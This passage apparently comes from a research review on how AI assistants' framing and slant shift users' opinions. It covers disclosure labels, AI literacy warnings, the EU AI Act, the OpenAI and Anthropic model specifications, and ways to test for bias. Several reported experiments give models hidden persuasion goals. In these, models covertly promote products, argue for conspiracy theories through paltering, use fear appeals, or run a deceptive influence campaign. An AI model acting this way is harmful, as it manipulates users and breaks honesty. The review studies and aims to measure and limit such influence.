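People who saw the instructions said they had argued more against the chatbot in their heads and rated it as colder and more manipulative, but they were hardly angrier. They also didn't leave sooner, sending an average of 3.4 messages compared with 3.0 in the group without disclosure. They seem to have kept listening but raised more objections, the opposite of what Tomaino's participants did when they believed they were talking to an AI.

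Some of the reduction may have occurred because people didn't want to admit that a chatbot had changed their opinion when they had read a few minutes earlier that it was trying to. The card also described the chatbot's goal, its method and its order to conceal the goal all together, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. Participants had to spend at least ten seconds on the card, and it might have less effect on users who had seen it many times.

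The evidence from shopping is less encouraging. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people whose chatbot secretly promoted a fifth of the catalogue chose a promoted book 61.2% of the time, compared with 22.4% for people who used a search engine that placed promoted books near the top. The researchers told another group that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored". This group still chose a promoted book 55.5% of the time.

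The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant. Its margin of error is about ±7 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 12 or 13 points. Even a 13-point reduction would leave the share of promoted choices far above the 20% expected by chance.

Both these shoppers and the people who saw the instructions in the political experiment knew that the chatbot was promoting something, but knowing this helped the shoppers less. Several differences might explain why. Someone who hears an argument for a tax can think of objections, but a shopper has few grounds for disputing the claim that she will enjoy a novel she has never read. She also has to choose something, and the chatbot selects and describes the options. She can't learn from a "Sponsored" label whether the promoted book is a bad choice or which unpromoted book would suit her better.

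The labels did not make the chatbot's influence obvious. After shopping, people named the products they thought the chatbot had favoured, and Salvi and colleagues calculated the share of these that had been promoted, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. The average was 35% with the labels and 18% without them. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the average fell to under 10%, but the chatbot was also less persuasive, with people choosing promoted books only 40.7% of the time.

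### A short lesson in AI literacy

A lesson about AI could protect people even when nobody discloses what a particular system is doing. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a one-paragraph lesson in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. The lesson explained that language models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also have "motives beyond just providing accurate information". People can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, it said, and the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

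In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each person's initial view, but for people near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose its side at random. Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

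The warning paragraph reduced the change by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the housing experiment and by 3.2 points in the other, where the reduction was just short of statistical significance on its own. Because the model usually argued against people's initial views, some of the change was probably regression to the mean, which no warning could prevent. If so, the warning removed more than 48% of the change caused by persuasion.

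Orchinik and Rand's warnings didn't significantly lower people's trust in generative AI. In Spearing's experiments, explaining AI's faults lowered trust but didn't clearly reduce the article's influence. Making people distrust AI in general seems neither necessary nor sufficient to protect them. This may be fortunate, because a user who distrusts every answer also loses the benefit of the accurate ones. But Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning also makes people resist an AI arguing for something true.

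Whether the lesson lasts is unknown. Participants read the paragraph shortly before the conversation, which makes it closer to a warning than to a course. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course, but errors planted in ChatGPT's output still misled them. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

### Why some warnings work and others don't

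One reason to expect specific disclosure to work better is that it changes what a reader can infer from a one-sided answer. Suppose she thinks a policy is as likely to be good as bad, and a fair assistant gives her only arguments in favour. If a fair assistant would do that for 80% of good policies and 20% of bad ones, she should now be 80% sure that the policy is good. An assistant instructed to favour the policy would give the same answer whether the policy was good or bad. If she knows about the instructions, she can infer nothing from the one-sidedness and should stay at 50% unless the arguments themselves convince her.

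A vague warning falls between these cases. If it leads her to think there is a one-in-ten chance that the assistant has such instructions, then she would expect a favourable answer for 82% of good policies and 28% of bad ones. She should be

0.82 / (0.82 + 0.28) ≈ 75%

sure that the policy is good, hardly less than before. A reader who thinks that the suggestions look balanced will probably put the chance lower still.

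By the same reasoning, disclosure should not remove all of a chatbot's influence, since a fact about a policy is true regardless of who chose to mention it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the instructions still moved by 6.3 points, and some movement was reasonable to the extent that the chatbot's information was accurate.

However, Orchinik and Rand did not find that specific warnings worked better than general ones. In their second experiment, people who got a general warning changed their attitudes by 3.2 points less than the control group, and people who were also told which side the model would argue for changed theirs by 3.5 points less. The margin of error on the difference between the two warnings is about ±3 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The specific warning may also have added little because people who know that chatbots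 can have motives can soon tell which side a chatbot is on when it keeps arguing against their view.

Autocomplete gives its users fewer clues, and most people in the Cornell experiments missed the slant. People who don't notice a slant can't connect a general warning to it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work if they appeared next to the suggestions as people write. The banner in the chatbot experiment stayed on screen throughout, but none of these experiments showed people a writing assistant's instructions while they wrote, so it is too early to conclude that disclosure can't protect writers.

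The content of a warning probably matters too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, like Orchinik and Rand, base their approach on persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people resist more when they recognise that somebody is trying to persuade them. ChatGPT's notice warns only of mistakes, so a reader may accept that an occasional date could be wrong without suspecting that the whole article favours one side. Warnings about mistakes helped in Vicente and Matute's task because students could compare the cells themselves, but a reader can't check a summary of the case for fracking that way.

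The political experiments in which disclosure worked all used a chatbot with instructions to persuade. An assistant that acquired a slant in training, or from the pages it searches, has no such instructions to disclose. If its operator published its actual instructions, users would find nothing about politics in them and might trust the assistant more. Vicente and Matute's fictitious AI comes closest to an exception, since its errors served no goal, but the researchers could state an error rate only because they knew the right answers. For opinions, the equivalent might be a notice that a model's answers tend to favour one side of an issue, but someone would have to measure that tendency first.

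### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act covers transparency. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* describes it as four separate obligations, covering AI that interacts with people, synthetic content, deepfakes, and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the interaction rule requires providers of systems such as chatbots to ensure that people clearly know they are dealing with an AI. This rule applies whatever the system's risk category.

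The rule took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the separate requirement to mark AI-generated content and make it detectable. The Commission published guidelines on 20 July. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, they are not binding but should shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

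Rauchfleisch and Jungherr modelled their plain label on the rule for chatbots in Article 50 of the EU AI Act and used the European Commission's badge for AI-generated content. The label made no detectable difference to persuasion. An addition to it halved persuasion, but the rule does not require that addition. Although separate laws limit manipulation, a provider can comply with the rule without telling users which position a chatbot favours or why.

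The rule can still serve a purpose, since people may want to know whether they are talking to a person even if the answer doesn't affect how persuasive they find the conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their result doesn't apply to labels on social media posts, where readers may have no other way to tell that an AI produced them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the EU's regulation on political advertising offers a better model for persuasive chatbots. It requires political advertisements to carry a label and the sponsor's name, and advertisers who use personal data to choose their audience must also explain how. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but a similar rule could require a campaign to disclose the instructions it gives its chatbot. Campaigns would have little reason to do this voluntarily, because people who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods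 less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A campaign could also publish a misleading version, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

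## What the evidence implies for how models should behave

Labels and warnings leave users to correct for a slant themselves. A company could instead try to keep the slant out of its assistant's answers, but it can't remove all framing, because an assistant has to put one point first, choose one word over another and leave out most of what it could mention. Refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem. In its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic a form of agenda, because it implicitly favours the status quo.

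Developers therefore have to decide which framing is acceptable, and the experiments suggest four rules they might adopt. To compare them, suppose a user pastes her council's leaflet about a housing plan into a chatbot and asks for help deciding whether to support it. The plan allows 400 flats near the railway station, 80 of them at reduced rents. The leaflet has nine paragraphs on the benefits and one, near the end, on traffic. The assistant could truthfully write that the plan provides 80 affordable homes, or that 80% of the flats would be offered at market prices.

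In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, one supporter of apartment buildings became a firm opponent after talking to a slanted chatbot, so what a chatbot emphasizes can matter a great deal on this subject.

### Balance between positions

The first rule would have the assistant give comparable space to the cases for and against the plan. Xu and colleagues' one-sided search summaries are the best argument for this rule, because a company that always presents both sides gives up most of the influence those summaries had. People on either side can also accept the rule without agreeing on who is right.

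The main drawback of equal space is that it misleads readers when the evidence is unequal. If a traffic study found that the plan would add 20 seconds to the average journey, a long paragraph on congestion would make a small problem look large. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI asked for attention to each position in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. These two standards can conflict. If most residents expect traffic jams but the study predicts hardly any, the paragraph on congestion should be long by the first standard but short by the second.

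Somebody also has to decide which positions to include. An answer divided into "for" and "against" omits the view of a resident who would support 250 flats but not 400. Even a balanced answer can change people's minds, as Fisher's neutral chatbot did.

### Fidelity to the source's tone and emphasis

A second rule would have the assistant keep the tone and proportions of whatever it summarises. Its summary of the leaflet would then be upbeat, with one brief mention of traffic. The rule makes most sense for product reviews, because it would stop summaries from turning criticism into praise and so leading readers to buy. Developers can also check a summary against the original text, but they have no such text to check against when they try to balance positions.

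But a faithful summary passes on the source's slant, and the user may mistake the council's publicity for the assistant's own assessment. The assistant can make this less likely by writing "the council argues that" before each benefit. Attribution helps less when a chatbot searches many pages and most of them favour one side, as in the ranked-choice voting experiment, because the answer as a whole can be one-sided even if each sentence is true to its source.

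The rule also conflicts with balance. If the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant would misreport the leaflet by adding objections it doesn't contain, unless it kept them separate. But she asked for help with a decision, and the leaflet contains only part of what she needs.

### Asking for the user's view first

The assistant could also start by asking the user what she thinks so far and what matters to her. She would then have to consider the plan before reading an answer that might lead her to stop. Giving their own answer first protected people from wrong AI advice in some experiments but not in others. Her reply would also contain information that no model can supply, such as whether she cares more about rents or quiet streets.

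Some users will find the question annoying, particularly if they came because they had no view. A more serious problem is that the answer reveals what the user would like to hear, and models tend to be sycophantic. A user who says she dislikes the plan may get a list of reasons to dislike it. If she says she is worried about parking, the assistant may write mostly about parking, much as narrow search terms return narrow results. A developer could reduce both biases by having the assistant ask about the user's priorities but not which side she is on, and then cover the main points on each side whatever she answers.

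### Stating the recommendation and what was left out

Under a fourth rule, the assistant would say openly that it recommends supporting the plan, give its main reason, and add that it has not looked at school places or at who pays for the new roads. ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people even without an argument, so users should at least be able to recognise advice. Listing these gaps also gives users something specific to look up, unlike a notice that the AI can make mistakes.

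However, every answer leaves out far more than an assistant could list, so the assistant has to choose which omissions to mention. If it has a slant, it might name a few trivial gaps and miss the important one. It also can't warn about a slant that its developer hasn't found.

The first half of the rule may seldom apply, because ChatGPT hardly ever made outright recommendations when the Algorithms+Elections Project tested it on voting advice. An assistant could truthfully say it wasn't recommending anything, and the user might then trust its one-sided description more.

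### Matching the rule to the task

None of the experiments described so far compared these rules, so any choice between them rests on indirect evidence. For the housing request, a reasonable answer would present the leaflet as the council's case, along with the strongest objections to it and the strength of the evidence for each point. The model could then ask the user about her priorities, and recommend something only if she still wanted a recommendation. This answer would be longer, though, and she may not finish reading it.

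Little of this works for autocomplete. A suggestion of a few words can't present two sides or list what it omits, and it makes no sense to question the writer before finishing her sentence. The second rule fits best if the writer's own text counts as the source. In the social media experiment, GPT-3 by default tended to follow the views of writers who took a firm position. But Röttger and colleagues found that an assistant can also exaggerate a view while following its direction.

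### Why accuracy is not enough

A simpler rule would require only that everything the assistant writes is true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of this rule. American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. Three of the experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the third of these, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

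| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by almost two-thirds and did little or no harm to the arguments against them. Part of the reduction came from the model not arguing for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting facts, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. The rest came from the other 85%, where the model did argue for the theory but had only 64% of the standard version's effect.

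The reduction seems to be split fairly evenly between weaker arguments and non-compliance, although Costello and colleagues attribute it largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply. By their figures, belief would have risen by about 7.6 points (0.64 × 11.9) if the model had always complied at the reduced strength. Weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 4 of the 7 points by which the effect fell, and non-compliance for the other 3.

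The instruction did not remove the effect, and false claims can't explain all of what remained. In the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as in the whole group. An AI fact-checker rated the claims, and even these conversations may have contained some false ones. But the result fits what Costello and colleagues call paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. For instance, a model could mention that governments have run secret experiments on their citizens and that aircraft leave visible trails, and let the user draw the wrong conclusion.

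An accuracy rule would probably help less with the housing plan. The fact-checker classified 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories as false, so an advocate limited to true claims had little to say for them. But there are many true points both for and against 400 new flats. The rule would stop the assistant from inventing a traffic study, but the assistant could still describe nine benefits and one drawback.

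Users can't be expected to notice this influence by themselves. In the first experiment, participants rated the model as about equally unbiased whichever side it argued. A second conversation that corrected the model's false claims lowered belief in the theory to below its starting point. But if the model has only selected from true facts, there are no false claims to correct, and somebody has to supply the missing context.

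The last experiment, with 1,272 people, tested newer models. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The developers of all four models have since released newer ones, which may behave differently. Still, GPT-5.2's results show that a capable model can favour accuracy even when its instructions allow it to invent evidence.

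### Persuasion and manipulation

Paltering is hard to place in Simon's distinction between persuasion by reasons and manipulation by deception. The user gets reasons that hold up when she checks them, but she can't see how the model selected them.

A more useful test may be whether the influence depends on the user not knowing how the assistant chose what to present. By this test, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was partly manipulative, since it lost half its effect when people saw its instructions. The other half came from arguments that still persuaded people who knew what the chatbot was doing.

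An unintended slant might also lose some of its influence if users knew about it. Intent matters for deciding whom to blame or punish, but a rule for how models should behave must also address the effect on users, or it will miss accidental slants.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

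Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Newsroom America reports that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer that preference from what it thinks they want to hear. The model should therefore give a balanced answer to the housing request even if the user's earlier messages suggest that she dislikes property developers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company had already revised the Spec on 18 August to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That revision is relevant to slanted questions, such as why the plan will ruin the town.

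The 2025 version gives more detail about framing. OpenAI barred the model from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" and listed selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as possible forms of steering. It also classed as lying the deliberate withholding of information that would materially change a user's understanding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the two versions and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. He reports that OpenAI left its "red-line" principles unchanged. In the 2025 text, these include a commitment not to let anyone use its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

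A good cause does not justify steering people either. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. An assistant shouldn't tilt its answer towards the housing plan, even if more homes would do people good.

The new Spec also comes close to the third rule. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to raise overlooked consequences and help users reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have already made. The assistant could ask whether the user has thought about rents, but it shouldn't assume that she would support the plan after more thought and base its answer on that assumption.

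*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, addresses many of the same issues. It rules out deliberately creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude should also not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. On contested political questions, it should by default offer balanced information in neutral terms and generally keep its own opinions to itself. Claude may choose what to emphasise out of compassion, for instance with someone who is grieving, provided that it doesn't mislead.

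The constitution connects these rules to scale, because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic therefore asks it to protect users' independent thinking. The worry about small shifts across many users applies equally to a slant that nobody chose. The constitution covers the general-access Claude models, and Anthropic notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

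Both companies therefore reject deliberate steering, including steering with true statements, and make balance the default on contested questions. They differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as rules of action and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character. Anthropic accepts in *Claude's new constitution* that specific rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, but warns that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. The four rules above have this problem, since each gives a poor answer to some version of the housing request.

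Neither company settles how models should handle unintended framing. Their bans on steering and deception concern what a model tries to do, but training data or search results can slant an answer without the model trying to. The defaults on objectivity and balance do apply to such a slant, because they describe the answer the user should get. But the companies don't specify how large a slant must be to break these defaults, or who should judge it. An instruction to be objective gives little help in choosing between "80 affordable homes" and "80% at market prices".

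Examples could fill some of this gap. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Framing produces many difficult cases, because two accurate, polite and relevant answers can still lead readers to different conclusions.

Personalisation is another unsettled area. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the reorganised Spec has new sections on how to use past chats and memories. Mowshowitz summarises part of this guidance as integrating the information silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but users can't allow for an influence they don't know about. The guidance against inferring a preferred perspective should limit the damage if models follow it. Around the time of the update, the Algorithms+Elections Project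 measured a slight lean towards users' own parties in ChatGPT's personalised answers, which suggests that this guidance is hard to follow completely.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models have more freedom. In one example from the 2025 Spec, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model complies when a user asks for its view. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The Spec prohibits third parties from customising ChatGPT itself in ways that introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. People who use the same model on a campaign's website don't have that protection, so they depend on the campaign, OpenAI's usage policies and the law.

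### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative AI systems outright. Four conditions have to be met together:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- These techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
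- As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation.

The first condition is the main obstacle to applying the ban to an unintended slant. It's hard to call a technique purposefully manipulative if nobody planned it and the developer doesn't know about it. "Subliminal" doesn't fit well either. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, give the example of sounds and images that people can't perceive, but users can read every word of a slanted answer, even if they miss the slant.

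On the other side, the second condition mentions effects as well as aims, and under the recitals a provider needn't intend to cause significant harm. The recitals also describe manipulative techniques as ones people may not be consciously aware of, and most users of the slanted writing assistants didn't notice the slant. A company that discovered a slant, saw that it was changing users' decisions and kept it for commercial reasons would find it harder to claim that it had no purpose. The Act's wording doesn't clearly settle such a case.

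Even a deliberate slant would often fall outside the ban because it wouldn't meet the other conditions. Kalla's stealthy chatbot had hidden instructions to persuade, but a slightly changed opinion on economic policy isn't obviously a significant harm, and neither is supporting or opposing 400 flats. The ban is more likely to cover a slanted health summary. If a company secretly told its assistant to list only the benefits of raw milk, and a parent relied on the answer and gave the milk to a child who became seriously ill, all four conditions might be met. If the same summary were one-sided only because of the search results the assistant happened to find, the ban probably still wouldn't apply, because the first condition wouldn't be met.

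## How to test a model for this influence

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to give balanced answers on contested questions by default. To enforce that default, they have to measure how far a model's answers depart from it. The cheapest tests score only the text of the answers. Others use a second language model to play the user, and the most expensive tests measure whether real people change their minds.

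### Scoring the text

Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often models add an interpretation when they summarise the news. They collected 15,499 BBC article summaries from 27 systems. A summary counted as framed if it presented events through an identifiable interpretation, for instance by stressing one aspect, assigning blame or using judgmental words. For one article, a person's summary reported that some burgers and sausages in South Africa contained donkey, water buffalo and goat meat, while a model's summary described a growing scandal.

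Three OpenAI models voted on each summary, and a linguistics expert labelled 320 of them as a check. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" verdicts, but also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had cleared. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore correct the jury's count:

framing rate = 0.778 × (share the jury calls framed) + 0.163 × (share the jury calls not framed)

If the jury labels 60% of a model's summaries as framed, the estimated rate is 53%. The formula gives at least 16.3%, even if the jury labels none of a model's summaries as framed. It also assumes that the jury makes the same errors with every model and topic. The 320 expert labels cover 27 systems, or about 12 each, which is too few to check this assumption for a particular model.

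This benchmark improves on the framing-change fraction by including human-written summaries for comparison. People framed about 53% of political summaries and 31% of those on health and science. Nearly all of the more capable models exceeded the human rate on politics, and many did so on health and science. The models tested include GPT-4 and older systems, so current assistants could have quite different rates.

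A yes-or-no label doesn't record which side the framing favours. A model whose framed summaries favoured the government and the opposition equally often would get the same score as one that always favoured the government, but only the second would consistently push readers towards one side.

The companies' own tests are better at detecting a one-sided lean. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help for opposing political sides, such as an essay defending each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and evidence. A pair would get a low score if one side received three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Anthropic's two models 94% and 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

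Newer models have little room to improve on this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. But a high score doesn't rule out slanted answers to neutral questions. A model could write equally good essays for and against the 400 flats near the station, yet stress the traffic whenever someone asks what the plan involves.

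OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to that situation. The test uses about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias. One of the three most common was asymmetric coverage, which means stressing one perspective or omitting others when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer. The older model o3 had the worst overall score, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI excluded answers that rely on web search, so the test doesn't measure any slant from the pages a chatbot finds.

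OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all replies, including those about recipes and computer code. If one reply in a thousand concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 10% of the political ones. At 18 billion messages a week, 0.01% would be 1.8 million replies.

Both companies use their own models as graders. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of a sample of pairs, while human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. This shows that the models grade consistently, but models trained on similar text could overlook the same slant. Graders can also misapply the criteria. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the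 user had asked.

A more basic limitation is that a score for the text doesn't show whether readers' opinions changed. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, investments or food supplements. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear, when its instructions called for such techniques, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about policy, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change.

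### Letting a language model play the user

A developer can estimate the effect on opinions without recruiting anyone by having a language model play the user and asking it for its opinion before and after the conversation. This is fast, cheap, and avoids manipulating real people, which is why *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of psychological manipulation, uses simulated users. But the result is only useful if the simulated user's answers change when a person's would.

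Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much results can depend on the set-up. She tested whether language models anchor on a first number, using nine models, three background instructions, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. That makes 2,430 combinations, each of which a researcher could defend. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, meaning answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. In people it is typically between 0.3 and 0.6.

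Some of this variation has nothing to do with simulation, since people also anchor more on some questions than on others, and the extremes of 2,430 estimates would lie far apart through chance alone. But simulating users adds choices that a study of people doesn't involve, such as which model to use and whether to tell it to act like a human. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could try several simulated users and report the one whose answers hardly changed. Vaccaro recommends that researchers preregister the full set of combinations and report all of them. Even then, nobody would know which combination behaves most like a person.

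Researchers have begun to test whether models change their opinions as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses real arguments to compare models' judgments with labels that the participants had verified. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated people changed their opinions more often than the real people they represented, but by smaller amounts. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find most convincing. Their opinion changes were statistically indistinguishable from people's only when the researchers gave them realistic starting opinions.

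Frequent small changes in simulated users' judgments are a particular problem because they look just like the effect of a slight slant. A developer could detect a shift that wouldn't occur in people. Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, Gemini used manipulative techniques more often than it had with real participants.

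Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run a deceptive influence campaign. A version of the model without the usual safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range that Anthropic associates with its upper threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive because the scores were close to the maximum and the targets were simulated. The test therefore couldn't establish whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their changed beliefs.

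Simulated users are still useful for exploring long conversations. A developer could run thousands of simulated conversations to find out whether an assistant's answers drift towards one side over twenty turns, then have people read the suspicious ones. The simulated users don't need to be persuaded as a person would for this, because they only have to ask plausible questions.

### Benchmarks of manipulation and human agency

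Several recent benchmarks measure something close to unintended framing, but none of those described here measures it directly. *CogManip* covers deception, emotional coercion and the exploitation of psychological weaknesses. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that the models that manipulate most in one task don't reliably manipulate most in another, and that the highest rates of manipulation required instructions that explicitly permitted it. Such instructions are unusual in real products. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, the model had a hidden goal in every conversation, so even its less manipulative version was meant to move people in a particular direction.

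*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif and Rosales Laguan, 2025) tested how well models detect manipulative text. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Llama 3 and other models scored between 65.2% and 89.7% and were consistently weak at spotting text that undermines a reader's autonomy. A model that misses such text is also a poor grader of it in the text tests.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures whether assistants support people's ability to direct their own lives. The benchmark has 3,000 simulated requests covering six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. A model grades each answer by deducting points from ten.

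The behaviour closest to framing is "Avoid Value Manipulation". In these tests, the user states an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, and must choose between it and a conventional benefit, such as money. The assistant loses points if it steers the user towards the conventional benefit. Anthropic's models supported human agency most overall but did worst on this behaviour. The tests can detect an assistant overriding a stated preference, but they don't include people who haven't formed a preference yet, for whom framing is probably more of a danger.

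### An experiment with real people

To find out whether an assistant's ordinary framing changes opinions, a developer needs a randomised experiment. For the housing plan, it could work like this:

1. **Baseline opinion.** A few weeks in advance, participants answer several questions about the plan, mixed with questions on unrelated subjects.
2. **Random assignment.** One group gets the default assistant and another a reframed version, which gives the same facts but changes the order or wording. It might say that 80% of the flats will cost the market price, where the default mentions 80 affordable homes. A third group reads the council's leaflet without AI.
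3. **An ordinary task.** Everyone writes a short message explaining the plan to a relative. Nobody instructs the assistant to persuade.
4. **Later opinion.** Participants answer the baseline questions again and decide whether to sign a petition about the plan.
5. **Follow-up.** They answer the same questions several weeks later.
6. **Awareness.** Participants say whether the assistant favoured a side and whether it influenced them. A random half answer this at the end of the first session and the rest after the follow-up, because the question itself might make people reconsider their opinions.

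The difference between the two AI groups measures the effect of framing, because both assistants give the same facts. The difference between the default assistant group and the group with no AI also includes the effect of anything people learn from using the assistant. If judgments in both AI groups shift in the same direction by the same amount, the facts are a more likely explanation than the framing.

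What the no-AI group is given can reverse the result. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that were as one-sided as the chatbot. In the health studies, where the cards supposedly came from a focus group's reviews, the chatbot without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's beliefs. If the control group had read nothing, the same chatbot might have looked persuasive. The most informative comparison is with what users would do without the assistant. For a local housing plan, that could well be reading the leaflet.

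Results from one country may not carry over to another. Of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them.

### How many people the experiment needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect the developer wants to detect. With n people in each group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of finding an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors:

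d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n = 15.7/d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2, as in the social media co-writing experiment, requires about 390 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.034, the size Kalla found over eight weeks, requires about 13,600 per group.

The baseline questions greatly reduce the number of people needed. If baseline answers have a correlation of 0.9 with later ones, they account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variation between people in the later answers. That leaves 19% of the variation to obscure the effect, so the experiment needs only 19% as many people.

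| Effect to detect (d) | People per group without a baseline | People per group if the baseline correlates 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 300 |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | 2,600 |

A correlation of 0.9 is optimistic, especially for a subject people have barely thought about. With a correlation of 0.7, detecting the smallest effect would require about 6,900 people per group. The developer should also recruit extra participants, since some won't return for the follow-up, and check that the groups lose similar shares of people. In BIT's chatbot experiment, the groups lost different shares.

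Three groups of 2,600 make 7,800 people. Paying each of them $1.50 per session, the rate Jakesch and colleagues paid for their writing task, would cost about $35,000 for three sessions. A large AI company could easily afford that for one topic, but less easily for hundreds of topics and every new model. It could use text tests to choose the topics where a slant seems most likely and to predict the slant's direction.

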